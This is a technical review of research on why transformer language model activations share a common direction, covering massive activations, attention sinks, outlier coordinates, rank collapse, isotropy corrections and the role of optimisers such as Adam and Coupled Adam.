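Some extreme values occur in only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a number in a hidden activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, Llama 2 7B produced about 40,000 numbers at each layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2.

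In that model, the massive values always appear in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token. Mistral 7B and several other models also have them at words such as "and" or "of". Outlier features are coordinates that are moderately large across many tokens. Using a standard definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version, none of which held massive values.

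The massive values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages left it at 69%. The model evidently depends on these values but uses them as constants, so they contain almost no information about how texts differ.

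Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, find that in Llama 2 7B the feed-forward block of the second layer adds these values to the residual stream. Later blocks add far less to the same coordinates, so the values persist until a block near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In the block that creates them, the output in each affected coordinate is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the normalised input, s is a direction shared by the affected coordinates, and λ is a large constant specific to each coordinate. An input that aligns with s therefore makes all these coordinates large at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to one coordinate of the block's input.

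The same tokens usually become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention from later positions regardless of their meaning. In Llama 2 7B, attention concentrates on the two tokens with massive values, starting in the layer after those values appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the sinks to amplification, which makes the first token nearly identical across inputs, so that it affects attention the same way each time. The link is not necessary, however, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive values but kept the sinks by changing how the model normalises its activations.

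Massive values have an enormous effect on one common measure of anisotropy. Collect the activations of a text as the rows of a matrix, and find the direction through the origin with the largest sum of squared components. That sum is σ₁², the square of the matrix's largest singular value, and p₁ is its share of the total squared length of all the rows. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on p₁. Let M be the squared length of the first activation, R the total squared length of the others, c = M/R, and α the length-weighted average of the squared cosine between the first activation and the others. Then

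p₁ ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1)

The proof takes the first activation's direction as a candidate. That direction captures all of M and a fraction α of R, so the best direction must capture at least that much.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then c is about 10, and p₁ is at least 0.91 even if α is 0. The other 999 activations could point evenly in all directions, which would make the average cosine almost exactly 0. The spectrum (the full set of singular values) would look nearly one-dimensional even though almost every pair of activations was at a right angle.

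Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this situation is common in middle layers. When the length of the start marker's activation rose sharply, the entropy of the spectrum fell, a pattern known as a compression valley. Changes in length and entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. In Pythia, the pattern appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training. In the compressed layers, α contributed little, so the largest singular value mostly reflected the length of one activation.

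They also tested the cause of the compression by deleting the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start marker in Llama 3 8B. The marker's activation then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of becoming about 100 times as long. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 rather than falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks remained after the compression was gone. The experiment is good evidence that massive values produce the compressed spectrum, but it did not measure the angles between ordinary tokens.

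Other measurements suggest that ordinary tokens share a direction too. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied activations in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, because extreme values interfere with training in 4-bit arithmetic. At the input to a late feed-forward block, almost every token had a positive cosine with the mean activation, and the mean had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the top singular direction. That input has presumably been normalised, which gives the tokens' activations similar lengths, so a single long activation could not produce this result.

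They then examined the largest 0.1% of individual values. For each, they divided the squared mean of its coordinate by the squared value. In deep layers, the median ratio was close to zero early in training and about 95% late in training. By then, most of these values were extreme because their coordinate had a large mean, rather than because of the particular token. The study covers one architecture at small scale, but it connects the outliers to the shared mean more directly than the older work does.

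Massive values also make centring risky. Suppose most activations in a sample have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, but one in every hundred has length 100 and these long ones all point the same way. The mean then has length 1. After it is subtracted, two ordinary activations have a dot product of about 1 and squared lengths of about 2, so their cosine is 0.5 and centring has reduced the angle between them from 90° to 60°. Leaving out the long activations when computing the mean avoids this. Scaling every activation to length 1 first would reduce the mean's length to 0.01, which is harmless.

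### Clusters

A single mean also describes a sample poorly if the activations form separate groups. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the activations of models such as BERT. They argued that the activations are isotropic once we account for these structures, even though the whole space looks like a narrow cone.

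The ten tight, perpendicular clusters in the earlier example had an average cosine of 0.1. Subtracting the overall mean moves the clusters from 90° to 96° apart and reduces the average cosine to zero, but activations within a cluster are still almost parallel. Subtracting each cluster's own mean removes the component that its members share.

*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) applies this repair to real activations, grouping them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and centring each group separately. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, while GPT-2 remained far from it, contrary to what Cai, Huang and colleagues had reported. The paper suggests that the results disagree because the earlier work relied on cosines to measure isotropy.

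That explanation is convincing, because if a cluster's members have similar lengths, centring it brings their average cosine close to zero whatever the cluster's shape. Even a cluster stretched along a single line would pass the test. Rudman and colleagues raise the same objection to the claim that zero-mean activations are isotropic. Using IsoScore, which ignores the mean, they found scores below 0.18 for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT. They computed these over all activations together, which leaves open whether activations are isotropic within clusters. The result for GPT-2 after centring by cluster is stronger evidence that they are not.

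Clusters also differ in which directions carry most of their variance, so *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* extends Mu and Viswanath's method by deleting each cluster's top directions separately. The paper reports that this makes activations more isotropic than deleting one set of directions from the whole space, even with fewer directions deleted.

Subtracting each cluster's mean may remove useful structure. Clusters in contextual models can correspond to verbs, nouns, punctuation, kinds of entity or senses of a word, and the subtraction deletes the differences between these groups. Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy, as IsoScore defines it, is incompatible with clusters and so conflicts with linear classification, which needs groups that a flat boundary can separate. Angles between activations in different clusters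 also become hard to interpret, because each cluster's activations are measured from that cluster's own mean.

### Comparing the repairs

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections on the same activations. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. The most reliable correction was standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It improved the correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT.

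Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. One to three coordinates in those layers have such high variance that they still determined which pairs looked similar. Mu and Viswanath's method, with seven directions deleted, gave poor results in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Deleting only one direction worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of deletions significantly improved the results for GPT-2.

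Standardisation is equivalent to centring the activations and then taking inner products with a diagonal metric matrix whose entries are one over the variance of each coordinate. It works when the excess variance lies along individual coordinates, as it does in these models. If the same variance lay along a direction that mixed hundreds of coordinates equally, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would barely reduce it. Reducing it would require a correction that uses the correlations between coordinates, such as full whitening.

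The same mean m, with the same large coordinates, could come from a constant that the model stores in every activation, a tendency for common tokens to point the same way, or a topic shared by all the sampled texts. A successful correction therefore does not show why the activations shared a mean. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to test predictions about something other than the angles, or change the suspected cause and measure the angles again.

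## Theories of why activations share a direction

A theory of representation shift has to explain why activations from separate texts point partly in the same direction. Several well-known arguments instead explain related effects, such as why the vectors of rare tokens cluster or why the representations of tokens within a single text become similar. Each argument needs a further step to account for the measured angles.

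### Gradients on rare tokens

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao, He and colleagues studied models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In a transformer trained to translate English into German, almost every pair of token vectors had a positive cosine. The researchers traced this to the effect of the softmax loss on rare tokens.

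Take the extreme case of a token that never occurs in the training text, and let w be its unembedding vector. Training covers M positions with final activations h₁, …, h_M. If all other vectors stay fixed, the part of the loss that depends on w is

(1/M) Σ log(exp(h_i·w) + C_i)

where C_i is the sum of exp(score) over all other tokens at position i. Its gradient with respect to w is

(1/M) Σ p_i h_i

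where p_i is the probability of the unseen token at position i. Gradient descent subtracts this, so each position pushes w away from its own activation. A token that does occur also has a pull towards the activations at positions where it is the correct answer, but for a rare token these pulls are few.

Suppose three activations are (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0), and an unseen token has a probability of 0.01 at each position. The average gradient for the token's embedding is (0.01, 0), so the embedding of every such token moves in the direction (−1, 0). If the first coordinates were 0 instead of 1, the gradient would be zero. Each embedding moves along the negative of a weighted average of the activations, so the movement is large only if the activations already share a direction.

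The formal version of the argument has the same premise. If some vector v has a negative dot product with every final activation, the unseen token's loss keeps falling however far w moves along v. Such a v exists exactly when the convex hull of the activations (the set of all their weighted averages) does not contain the origin.

Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation almost always creates this condition. Before LayerNorm applies its learned scale g_k and shift b_k to each coordinate k, the coordinates of an activation sum to zero. For every resulting activation h, the sum of h_k/g_k therefore equals the sum of b_k/g_k, which is a constant. Unless this constant is zero, all the activations lie on a flat surface that misses the origin.

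The proof is correct, but its condition can hold while barely affecting angles. If every scale is 1 and the shifts are small, with an average of 0.01, the component along the guaranteed direction is 1% of each activation's length, which adds 0.0001 to the average cosine. RMSNorm, which Llama and Gemma use, does not subtract the mean or add a shift, so the guarantee does not apply to those models.

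To cover rare tokens, Gao and colleagues split the loss into a share 1 − ε from sentences without the token and a share ε from sentences with it. If the first part is strongly convex with constant α, and the second stays below B in absolute value and has curvature of at least −β, then for small ε the squared distance between the best vector for the rare token and the best vector for an unseen one is at most 4εB/(α − ε(α + β)). This bound shrinks to zero with ε. The strong convexity has to come from something like a penalty on vector length, because otherwise the minimum can lie at infinity. Gao and colleagues also propose a penalty on the cosines between token vectors, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, prove that this penalty is not enough to prevent the clustering.

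The embeddings of rare tokens enter the residual stream only when those tokens occur, so they can hardly shift the average hidden activation in ordinary text. A shared direction more plausibly comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation h. This gradient is Σ p_j w_j − w_y, where p_j is the predicted probability of token j, w_j is its unembedding vector, and y is the correct token. Adding the same vector to every w_j leaves the gradient unchanged, so an offset that all unembedding vectors share has no effect on h. But if the unembedding vectors of rare tokens cluster on one side and those of common tokens don't, a component of h pointing away from the cluster lowers the scores of all the rare tokens. Training could therefore give every late activation this same component, which would act as a constant bias against rare tokens.

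If rare tokens cause the shift, the mean final activation should have a negative dot product with their unembedding vectors, once we subtract the average unembedding vector from them. Models without rare tokens should also show little or no shift. The second prediction does not hold in general, because *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* reports high average cosines in models that read and predict single characters or bytes. Rare tokens may still contribute in ordinary models, but they can't be the only cause.

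### Attention as an average

An attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors, because its weights are never negative and add up to 1. Averaging shrinks the vectors' independent variation and keeps whatever they share.

The arithmetic is the same as for pooling, except that the model does the averaging and the weights can differ. If each token's vector is μ + e_j, where μ is shared by all texts and e_j is an independent deviation, then the average with weights a_j is μ + Σ a_j e_j. Averaging multiplies the expected squared length of the deviation by Σ a_j², which is 1/n for n equal weights.

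Suppose that the mean μ has a squared length of 1 and the deviations from it have a variance of 9, summed over coordinates. Two single vectors then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging nine vectors reduces the variance to 1, so the cosine between two such averages is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the angle falls from 84° to 60°. The effect depends on attention being spread out. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one token and divides the rest equally among the other eight, the cosine rises only to 0.12. The head's learned matrices can also amplify μ or remove it.

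If μ is zero and the weights are equal, every position in a text receives the same average, so the cosine between any two positions is 1. The averages of two separate texts contain different deviations, and their expected dot product is 0. In a left-to-right model, where each position averages only the tokens so far, positions s and t of the same text (with s < t) have a cosine of about √(s/t), or 0.67 for positions 400 and 900. Separate texts are still at 90°. Averaging can therefore amplify a mean that separate texts already share, but it can't give them a shared mean if they don't have one.

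Feed-forward blocks can give activations a shared direction even before training. In a block with random weights and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each coordinate before the ReLU is roughly a standard normal variable if the input has a suitable length. After the ReLU, the coordinate has a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. Two inputs at right angles therefore produce vectors with a cosine of about 0.40²/0.5 = 0.32, an angle of 71°, and multiplying by a second random matrix roughly preserves that angle. If the block's outputs are as long as its inputs, adding each input to its output gives two vectors with a cosine of about 0.16.

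Llama and Mistral use gated blocks, while Pythia does not. A gate multiplies each coordinate by a second number, which is as likely to be negative as positive under random weights, so the push toward a shared direction cancels. Pythia also has learned bias vectors, which add the same constant to every activation, and Llama and Mistral have none. Both differences fit the much higher average cosine that Schulte and Rügamer measured in Pythia, but a comparison of three trained models can't confirm either explanation.

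### Rank collapse

Repeated averaging by attention over many layers can give all tokens of a text the same vector. The matrix whose rows are the token vectors then has rank 1, so researchers call this rank collapse. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) analysed networks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks or skip connections (the additions that form the residual stream).

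Let r be the size of what remains after subtracting the best-fitting single vector from every token. Dong and colleagues prove that each layer reduces this remainder to at most c·r³, where c depends on the weights and the number of heads, provided c·r² is below 1 at the start. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bounds after three successive layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007. The cube arises because the attention weights also depend on the tokens. When tokens differ by an amount of order r, the parts of their attention scores that affect the averaging differ by order r². The attention weights are therefore nearly the same at every position, and their small differences multiply the differences of order r between tokens, giving r³. In experiments, Dong and colleagues also saw the tokens collapse toward a single vector when the condition on c·r² was not met.

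Dong and colleagues also show that skip connections can prevent collapse, but they prove only that suitable weights exist. For instance, setting the attention output to zero leaves the tokens unchanged. Feed-forward blocks can slow the collapse, while layer normalisation doesn't stop it. When they removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens of each text rapidly became identical. This is a harsh test, because the feed-forward blocks receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

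Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) found in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that skip connections slow tokens' convergence toward a shared direction but don't necessarily stop it. They assume random initial weights, equal attention weights and linear feed-forward blocks. If the model multiplies each attention block's output by α before adding it to the residual stream, each block multiplies the expected squared length of a text's mean vector by 1 + α² but leaves the tokens' deviations from that mean unchanged. With a fixed α, the mean eventually dominates and the cosine between the text's tokens approaches 1.

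Noci and colleagues calculate this for the tokens of one text, but the same recursion also works for separate texts. The table shows its results with α = 1 for texts of nine tokens, starting from the variance of 9 in the earlier example.

| Attention layers | Same text, shared mean | Separate texts, shared mean | Same text, zero mean | Separate texts, zero mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
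| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0 |

The cosine between activations from different texts levels off at 0.5, the same value that a single plain average gives. So even if the activations within each text collapse completely, different texts stay 60° apart in this example, or 90° apart if they had no shared mean to begin with.

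The collapse is also avoidable. Noci and colleagues prove that setting α to a multiple of 1/√L in a network of L layers keeps the alignment below 1 at any depth. With α = 1/√L, the cosines in the example never exceed 0.33 within a text or 0.20 between texts. Normalising the input of each block, as most recent models do, also slowed the rise in alignment in their experiments, presumably because the blocks' outputs stay the same size while the stream grows. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds that dropout, which randomly zeroes coordinates during training, also makes the correlation between tokens settle below 1. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that longer contexts can cause collapse too. A random attention matrix has one eigenvalue much larger than the rest, and the paper suggests projecting out the corresponding direction.

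A model in full collapse would also be hard to train. Noci and colleagues show that the typical size of the gradient on the matrices that determine the attention weights shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between tokens. Models that trained successfully therefore probably stayed far from collapse.

If the averaging theory is right, cosines should rise over the layers, and faster within a text than between texts. In Llama, cosines within a prompt do rise, but those between separate prompts stay near 0.2 across layers. Averaging therefore probably explains much of the alignment within prompts, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of the offset that separate prompts share. Under this theory, diffuse attention should also produce more alignment than sharp attention. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* suggests nearly the opposite, that training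 favours sharp attention and a shared drift helps produce it. Experiments that alter the attention mechanism could help decide between the two.

### Does the output softmax cause the shift?

Hu and colleagues state that the representation shift "arises from the Softmax operation". Their argument relies on the fact that softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the output. An invertible linear map of the final activations doesn't change it either, if the compensating map is applied to the unembedding vectors. Many geometries therefore produce identical predictions.

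The added vector and the linear map don't explain why the angles between a trained model's activations aren't centred on 90°. The added vector changes only the unembedding vectors. The linear map does change the activations, but it keeps the origin in place. If the activations are spread symmetrically around the origin, they remain so under every such map, with an average cosine of 0.

When the activations do have a shared mean, the invariance allows almost any size of shift. Suppose the final activations are (1, 3) and (1, −3), equally often. Their average cosine, including self-pairs, is 0.1. Multiplying the first coordinate by 9 raises it to 0.9, and dividing the first coordinate by 3 lowers it to 0.01. Rescaling the first coordinate of the unembedding vectors by the inverse factor keeps every score the same. The softmax is therefore identical in all three versions, so it can't determine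 the size of the shift.

GloVe word vectors also share a direction, with an average cosine of around 0.1, although GloVe is trained by minimising a weighted squared error without a softmax. An output softmax is therefore not necessary for a shared direction, at least in static word vectors.

The softmax could be the cause only if something in training favored the shifted geometry over the equivalent ones. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about a different geometric property. It models sentences and next tokens as sharing a set of yes-or-no concepts. Part of the loss then reduces to an exponential loss for separating two cases, such as male and female. Many directions would separate the cases, but gradient descent converges on the one with the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that,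 with the activations held fixed, this makes differences such as king − queen and man − woman parallel in the unembedding space.

They also argue that the same preference of gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't single out that product. Subtracting one activation from another cancels any offset they share, so this result is compatible with a shift in the raw activations. They derive a particular geometry from the optimiser, a step missing from Hu and colleagues' argument.

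A direct test would leave the attention layers unchanged and replace the output softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for every token, which removes the freedom to add a vector. If the shift remained, the output softmax would not be its cause. The softmax inside attention would need its own test, because it makes attention an average.

### Correlated and common concepts

Some alignment reflects what the texts are about. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the finding that models such as word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate

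(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i is the frequency of word i. The value is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often. Related words should therefore be less than 90° apart.

For the months of the year, P_ij depends mainly on the time between the two months. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry arranges the vectors in a closed loop, and they find matching patterns in the activations of large language models. In word vectors, the loop remains even after they delete all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, because seasonal words such as "ski" still indicate the time of year. A correction that moved all these angles to 90° would discard information about the calendar.

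The theory describes the months after subtracting their average vector, so it doesn't explain a shared offset. The co-occurrence statistics also don't predict a positive offset across the whole vocabulary. If we draw two words independently, each in proportion to its frequency, the average of P_ij/(P_i P_j) is 1, the chance level. The expression above is a concave function of that ratio and equals 0 when the ratio is 1, so its average is at most 0. The average of the expression can still be positive within a group of related words. Months presumably co-occur more often than they would by chance, which would give their uncentred vectors a component in common.

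Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion about superposition. Overlap between concept directions can help a network reconstruct features, although the usual account treats any overlap as a source of error. Suppose two features always have the same value f and the network has one dimension for both. If w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, the directions are fully aligned and the network reconstructs the first feature exactly, as ½f + ½f = f, where the second ½f is interference from the other feature.

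To study less extreme correlations, researchers trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Aligned directions need less total weight. In the linear case, their squared weights sum to the number of dimensions, whereas the usual arrangement needs about one unit per feature. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the cycle. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in pairs of opposite directions, and with 12 they made all the features orthogonal.

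Prieto and colleagues note that in a linear network the learned bias accounts for the features' average values, so the features' directions depend only on how the features vary around those averages. Their theory, like that of Karkada and colleagues, explains why related concepts align but not why all activations would share an offset.

A simpler possible cause of an offset is that some concepts are present in most texts. Suppose concepts have orthogonal directions, occur independently and have strength 1 when present. If concept i is present in a share p_i of texts, two separate activations have an expected dot product of Σ p_i² and an expected squared length of Σ p_i. With 800 concepts each present 2% of the time, the average cosine is about 0.02. Adding one concept that is always present, such as "this is English prose", at twice the strength of the others raises the average to about 0.2,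 the level in Llama.

We can test whether the mean activation comes from the content of the texts or from a constant built into the model by changing the reference sample. If it comes from the content, its direction should differ between samples of names, program code and conversation. If it comes from bias vectors or the feed-forward blocks' nonlinear functions, its direction should stay much the same.

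## Training experiments on the causes

Changing the reference sample can show that a shared direction is built into a model, but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to train models that differ in one respect, such as the optimiser or the form of attention, and compare them. Several groups have done this since 2023, but most measured token embeddings, outlier coordinates or attention sinks. An intervention can remove any of these without changing the average angle between hidden activations.

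### Is anisotropy inherent to attention?

The best-known claim about attention, that anisotropy is inherent to it, relies mainly on evidence from existing models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot first made the claim in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) and extended it a year later in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. They averaged cosines over pairs of activations drawn from across a Wikipedia validation set, so most pairs came from different texts. Two of the character-level models they tested, CharacterBERT and one version of CANINE, are a weak test of the rare-token explanation because they still predict words or word fragments. ByT5, MANTa-LM and the other version of CANINE read and predict characters or bytes, and they were even more anisotropic.

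Three families of speech transformers had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among vision transformers, however, MiT was close to isotropic throughout and ViT had low values in all layers. Self-attention is therefore not sufficient for anisotropy. It isn't necessary either, since ResNet-50, a convolutional network without attention, was anisotropic too. (ResNet-50 ends each block with a ReLU, so its activations have no negative coordinates and no two of them can be more than 90° apart.)

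The researchers also tested a single untrained block. They drew 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, added the same vector b to every embedding, and ran the result through a block with BERT's initial random weights. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, whatever the length of b. Most of the alignment comes from b itself, since the inputs already have an average cosine of about 0.5 when b is as long as a typical embedding. The small increase could add up over many layers, but training could also reverse it.

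Godey and colleagues studied training using MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published checkpoints. An attention head computes its weights from dot products between a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. As training progressed, the average query and average key of almost every head came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. The researchers suggest that this alignment helps sharpen attention by making the dot products larger. But the dot product of the two averages adds the same amount to every key's score, which doesn't change the softmax output. Only differences between individual keys along the average query can sharpen attention. The researchers say that their results show correlated factors, not causes.

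Machina and Mercer (2024) replied to the first of these papers in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reporting that the large Pythia models are nearly isotropic. They trace the isotropy to the final normalisation step. Schulte and Rügamer measured an average cosine of 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B, but they also found that it dropped sharply after that step. The two sets of measurements are compatible because the same model can evidently have aligned activations in its middle layers and well-spread ones at its output. Both are also consistent with the claim by Godey and colleagues, which is only that nearly every transformer is anisotropic in at least some layers.

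*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports that Machina and Mercer attribute Pythia's isotropy to its separate embedding and unembedding matrices. But Pythia differs from other models in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether the separate matrices are the cause. A proper test would be to train the same model once with shared matrices and once with separate ones, and measure the angles before and after the final normalisation.

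### Adam and outlier coordinates

The optimiser is easier to vary. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so every weight moves by a similar amount, however large its gradient.

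This makes Adam depend on the coordinate system. For a gradient of (3, 0.3), Adam's first step is along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, the gradient becomes (1.91, 2.33) and the step is again along (1, 1), which is the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates. SGD takes the same step either way. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) sorts optimisers by a symmetry of this kind in simple matrix models. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo have the symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp do not.

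Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam after ruling out other causes. In a 200-million-parameter model whose activations had 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes exceeded 6 in magnitude. To measure such outliers without a threshold, they used an activation's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme.

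They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike, and the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss, so limited numerical precision was an unlikely cause. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. Kurtosis in the stream fell to 3, but it stayed high in the coordinates that the blocks used. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small outliers appeared in the blocks' coordinates. Large outliers apparently develop only when the layers share a coordinate system.

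Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution under Adam and stayed close to that value under SGD. The SGD model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so undertraining doesn't explain the difference.

We can infer very little about angles from kurtosis, however. Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates, of which one is always 30 and the others are independent standard normal values. Each activation has a kurtosis of about 225, and the average cosine is 900/1,899, or 0.47. If the large coordinate is 30 or −30 at random, the kurtosis is the same but the average cosine is 0. If we instead apply the same random rotation to all the original activations, the kurtosis falls to about 3 while every angle stays the same. A kurtosis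 of 3 can therefore mean either that the shared direction has disappeared or that it no longer lines up with a coordinate.

This limits what we can conclude from OrthoAdam, the optimiser that Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Attention to Activation*. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Kaul and colleagues combined it with a change to attention called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The attention weights can then add up to less than 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read doesn't have to put its weight anywhere. They trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with each combination:

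| Attention | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 2% |

The last column gives the share of head and position pairs in which the first token receives the most attention. Softmax-1 removes the attention sink and reduces the first token's kurtosis by about two thirds, but it does not affect outliers at other positions. OrthoAdam removes most of those other outliers but leaves the first token nearly as extreme as before. The four models predict text about equally well, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 22.7 and 23.1.

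The effects of the two changes are harder to separate in a Llama 2 model of the same size. OrthoAdam alone left every measurement within about 2% of its value under Adam, but OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced kurtosis at other positions from 170 to 7. This suggests that the effects of the two changes can depend on each other, although Kaul and colleagues describe the sink and the outliers as unrelated.

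Shorter training runs suggest that normalisation, like the optimiser, can cause outliers by treating coordinates differently. With OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and a normalisation step with one learned scale for all coordinates, kurtosis was 3.0. It rose to 381 when each coordinate had its own scale, as in Llama. In the same set of runs, SGD with momentum gave a kurtosis of 5 and a better perplexity than Adam, but it was trained for eight times as many steps.

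Kaul and colleagues explain OrthoAdam with an idealised activation that has one huge coordinate, which a rotation spreads evenly across the coordinates. This rotation doesn't change the angles between activations. OrthoAdam may change them in practice, since it affects the course of training rather than just rotating a finished model, but testing this would require measuring cosines.

Kaul and colleagues found no loss of performance, but Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space.

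### Coupled Adam and token embeddings

Adam also affects the average token embedding, through a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues argue that the gradient at every position pushes the embeddings of all incorrect tokens away from the activation h. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the correct token's movement toward h balances these pushes. If the model gives token i a probability p_i, SGD moves the correct token's vector by a multiple of (1 − p_i)h and every other vector by the same multiple of −p_i h. The probabilities add up to 1, so the movements add up to zero and the mean embedding doesn't change.

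Adam upsets this balance because it divides each token's movement by the root of its average squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so a token 100 times rarer than a common one moves about 10 times as far for the same gradient. If SGD would move the common token by +1 and the rare one by −1, Adam moves them in a ratio of about +1 to −10, and their mean shifts.

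Coupled Adam replaces each token's average squared gradient with the average over the whole vocabulary, which restores the balance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the embeddings used standard Adam or Coupled Adam. The table shows the mean-norm ratio of the embeddings for some of these pairs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
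|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The values for the two smaller sizes are averages over three runs, and those for the larger sizes come from one run each. In the last row, the average cosine would fall from 0.17 to 0.02 if all embeddings had the same length. Using SGD for the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model also gave ratios of 0.01 to 0.02, as expected from the argument. This is strong evidence that Adam's token-by-token scaling causes most of the shift in token embeddings.

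The remaining shift grows with model size and amount of training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that it comes from using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Their argument covers only the gradients from the output layer, and gradients from the input side need not cancel. They did not test this by training a version with separate matrices.

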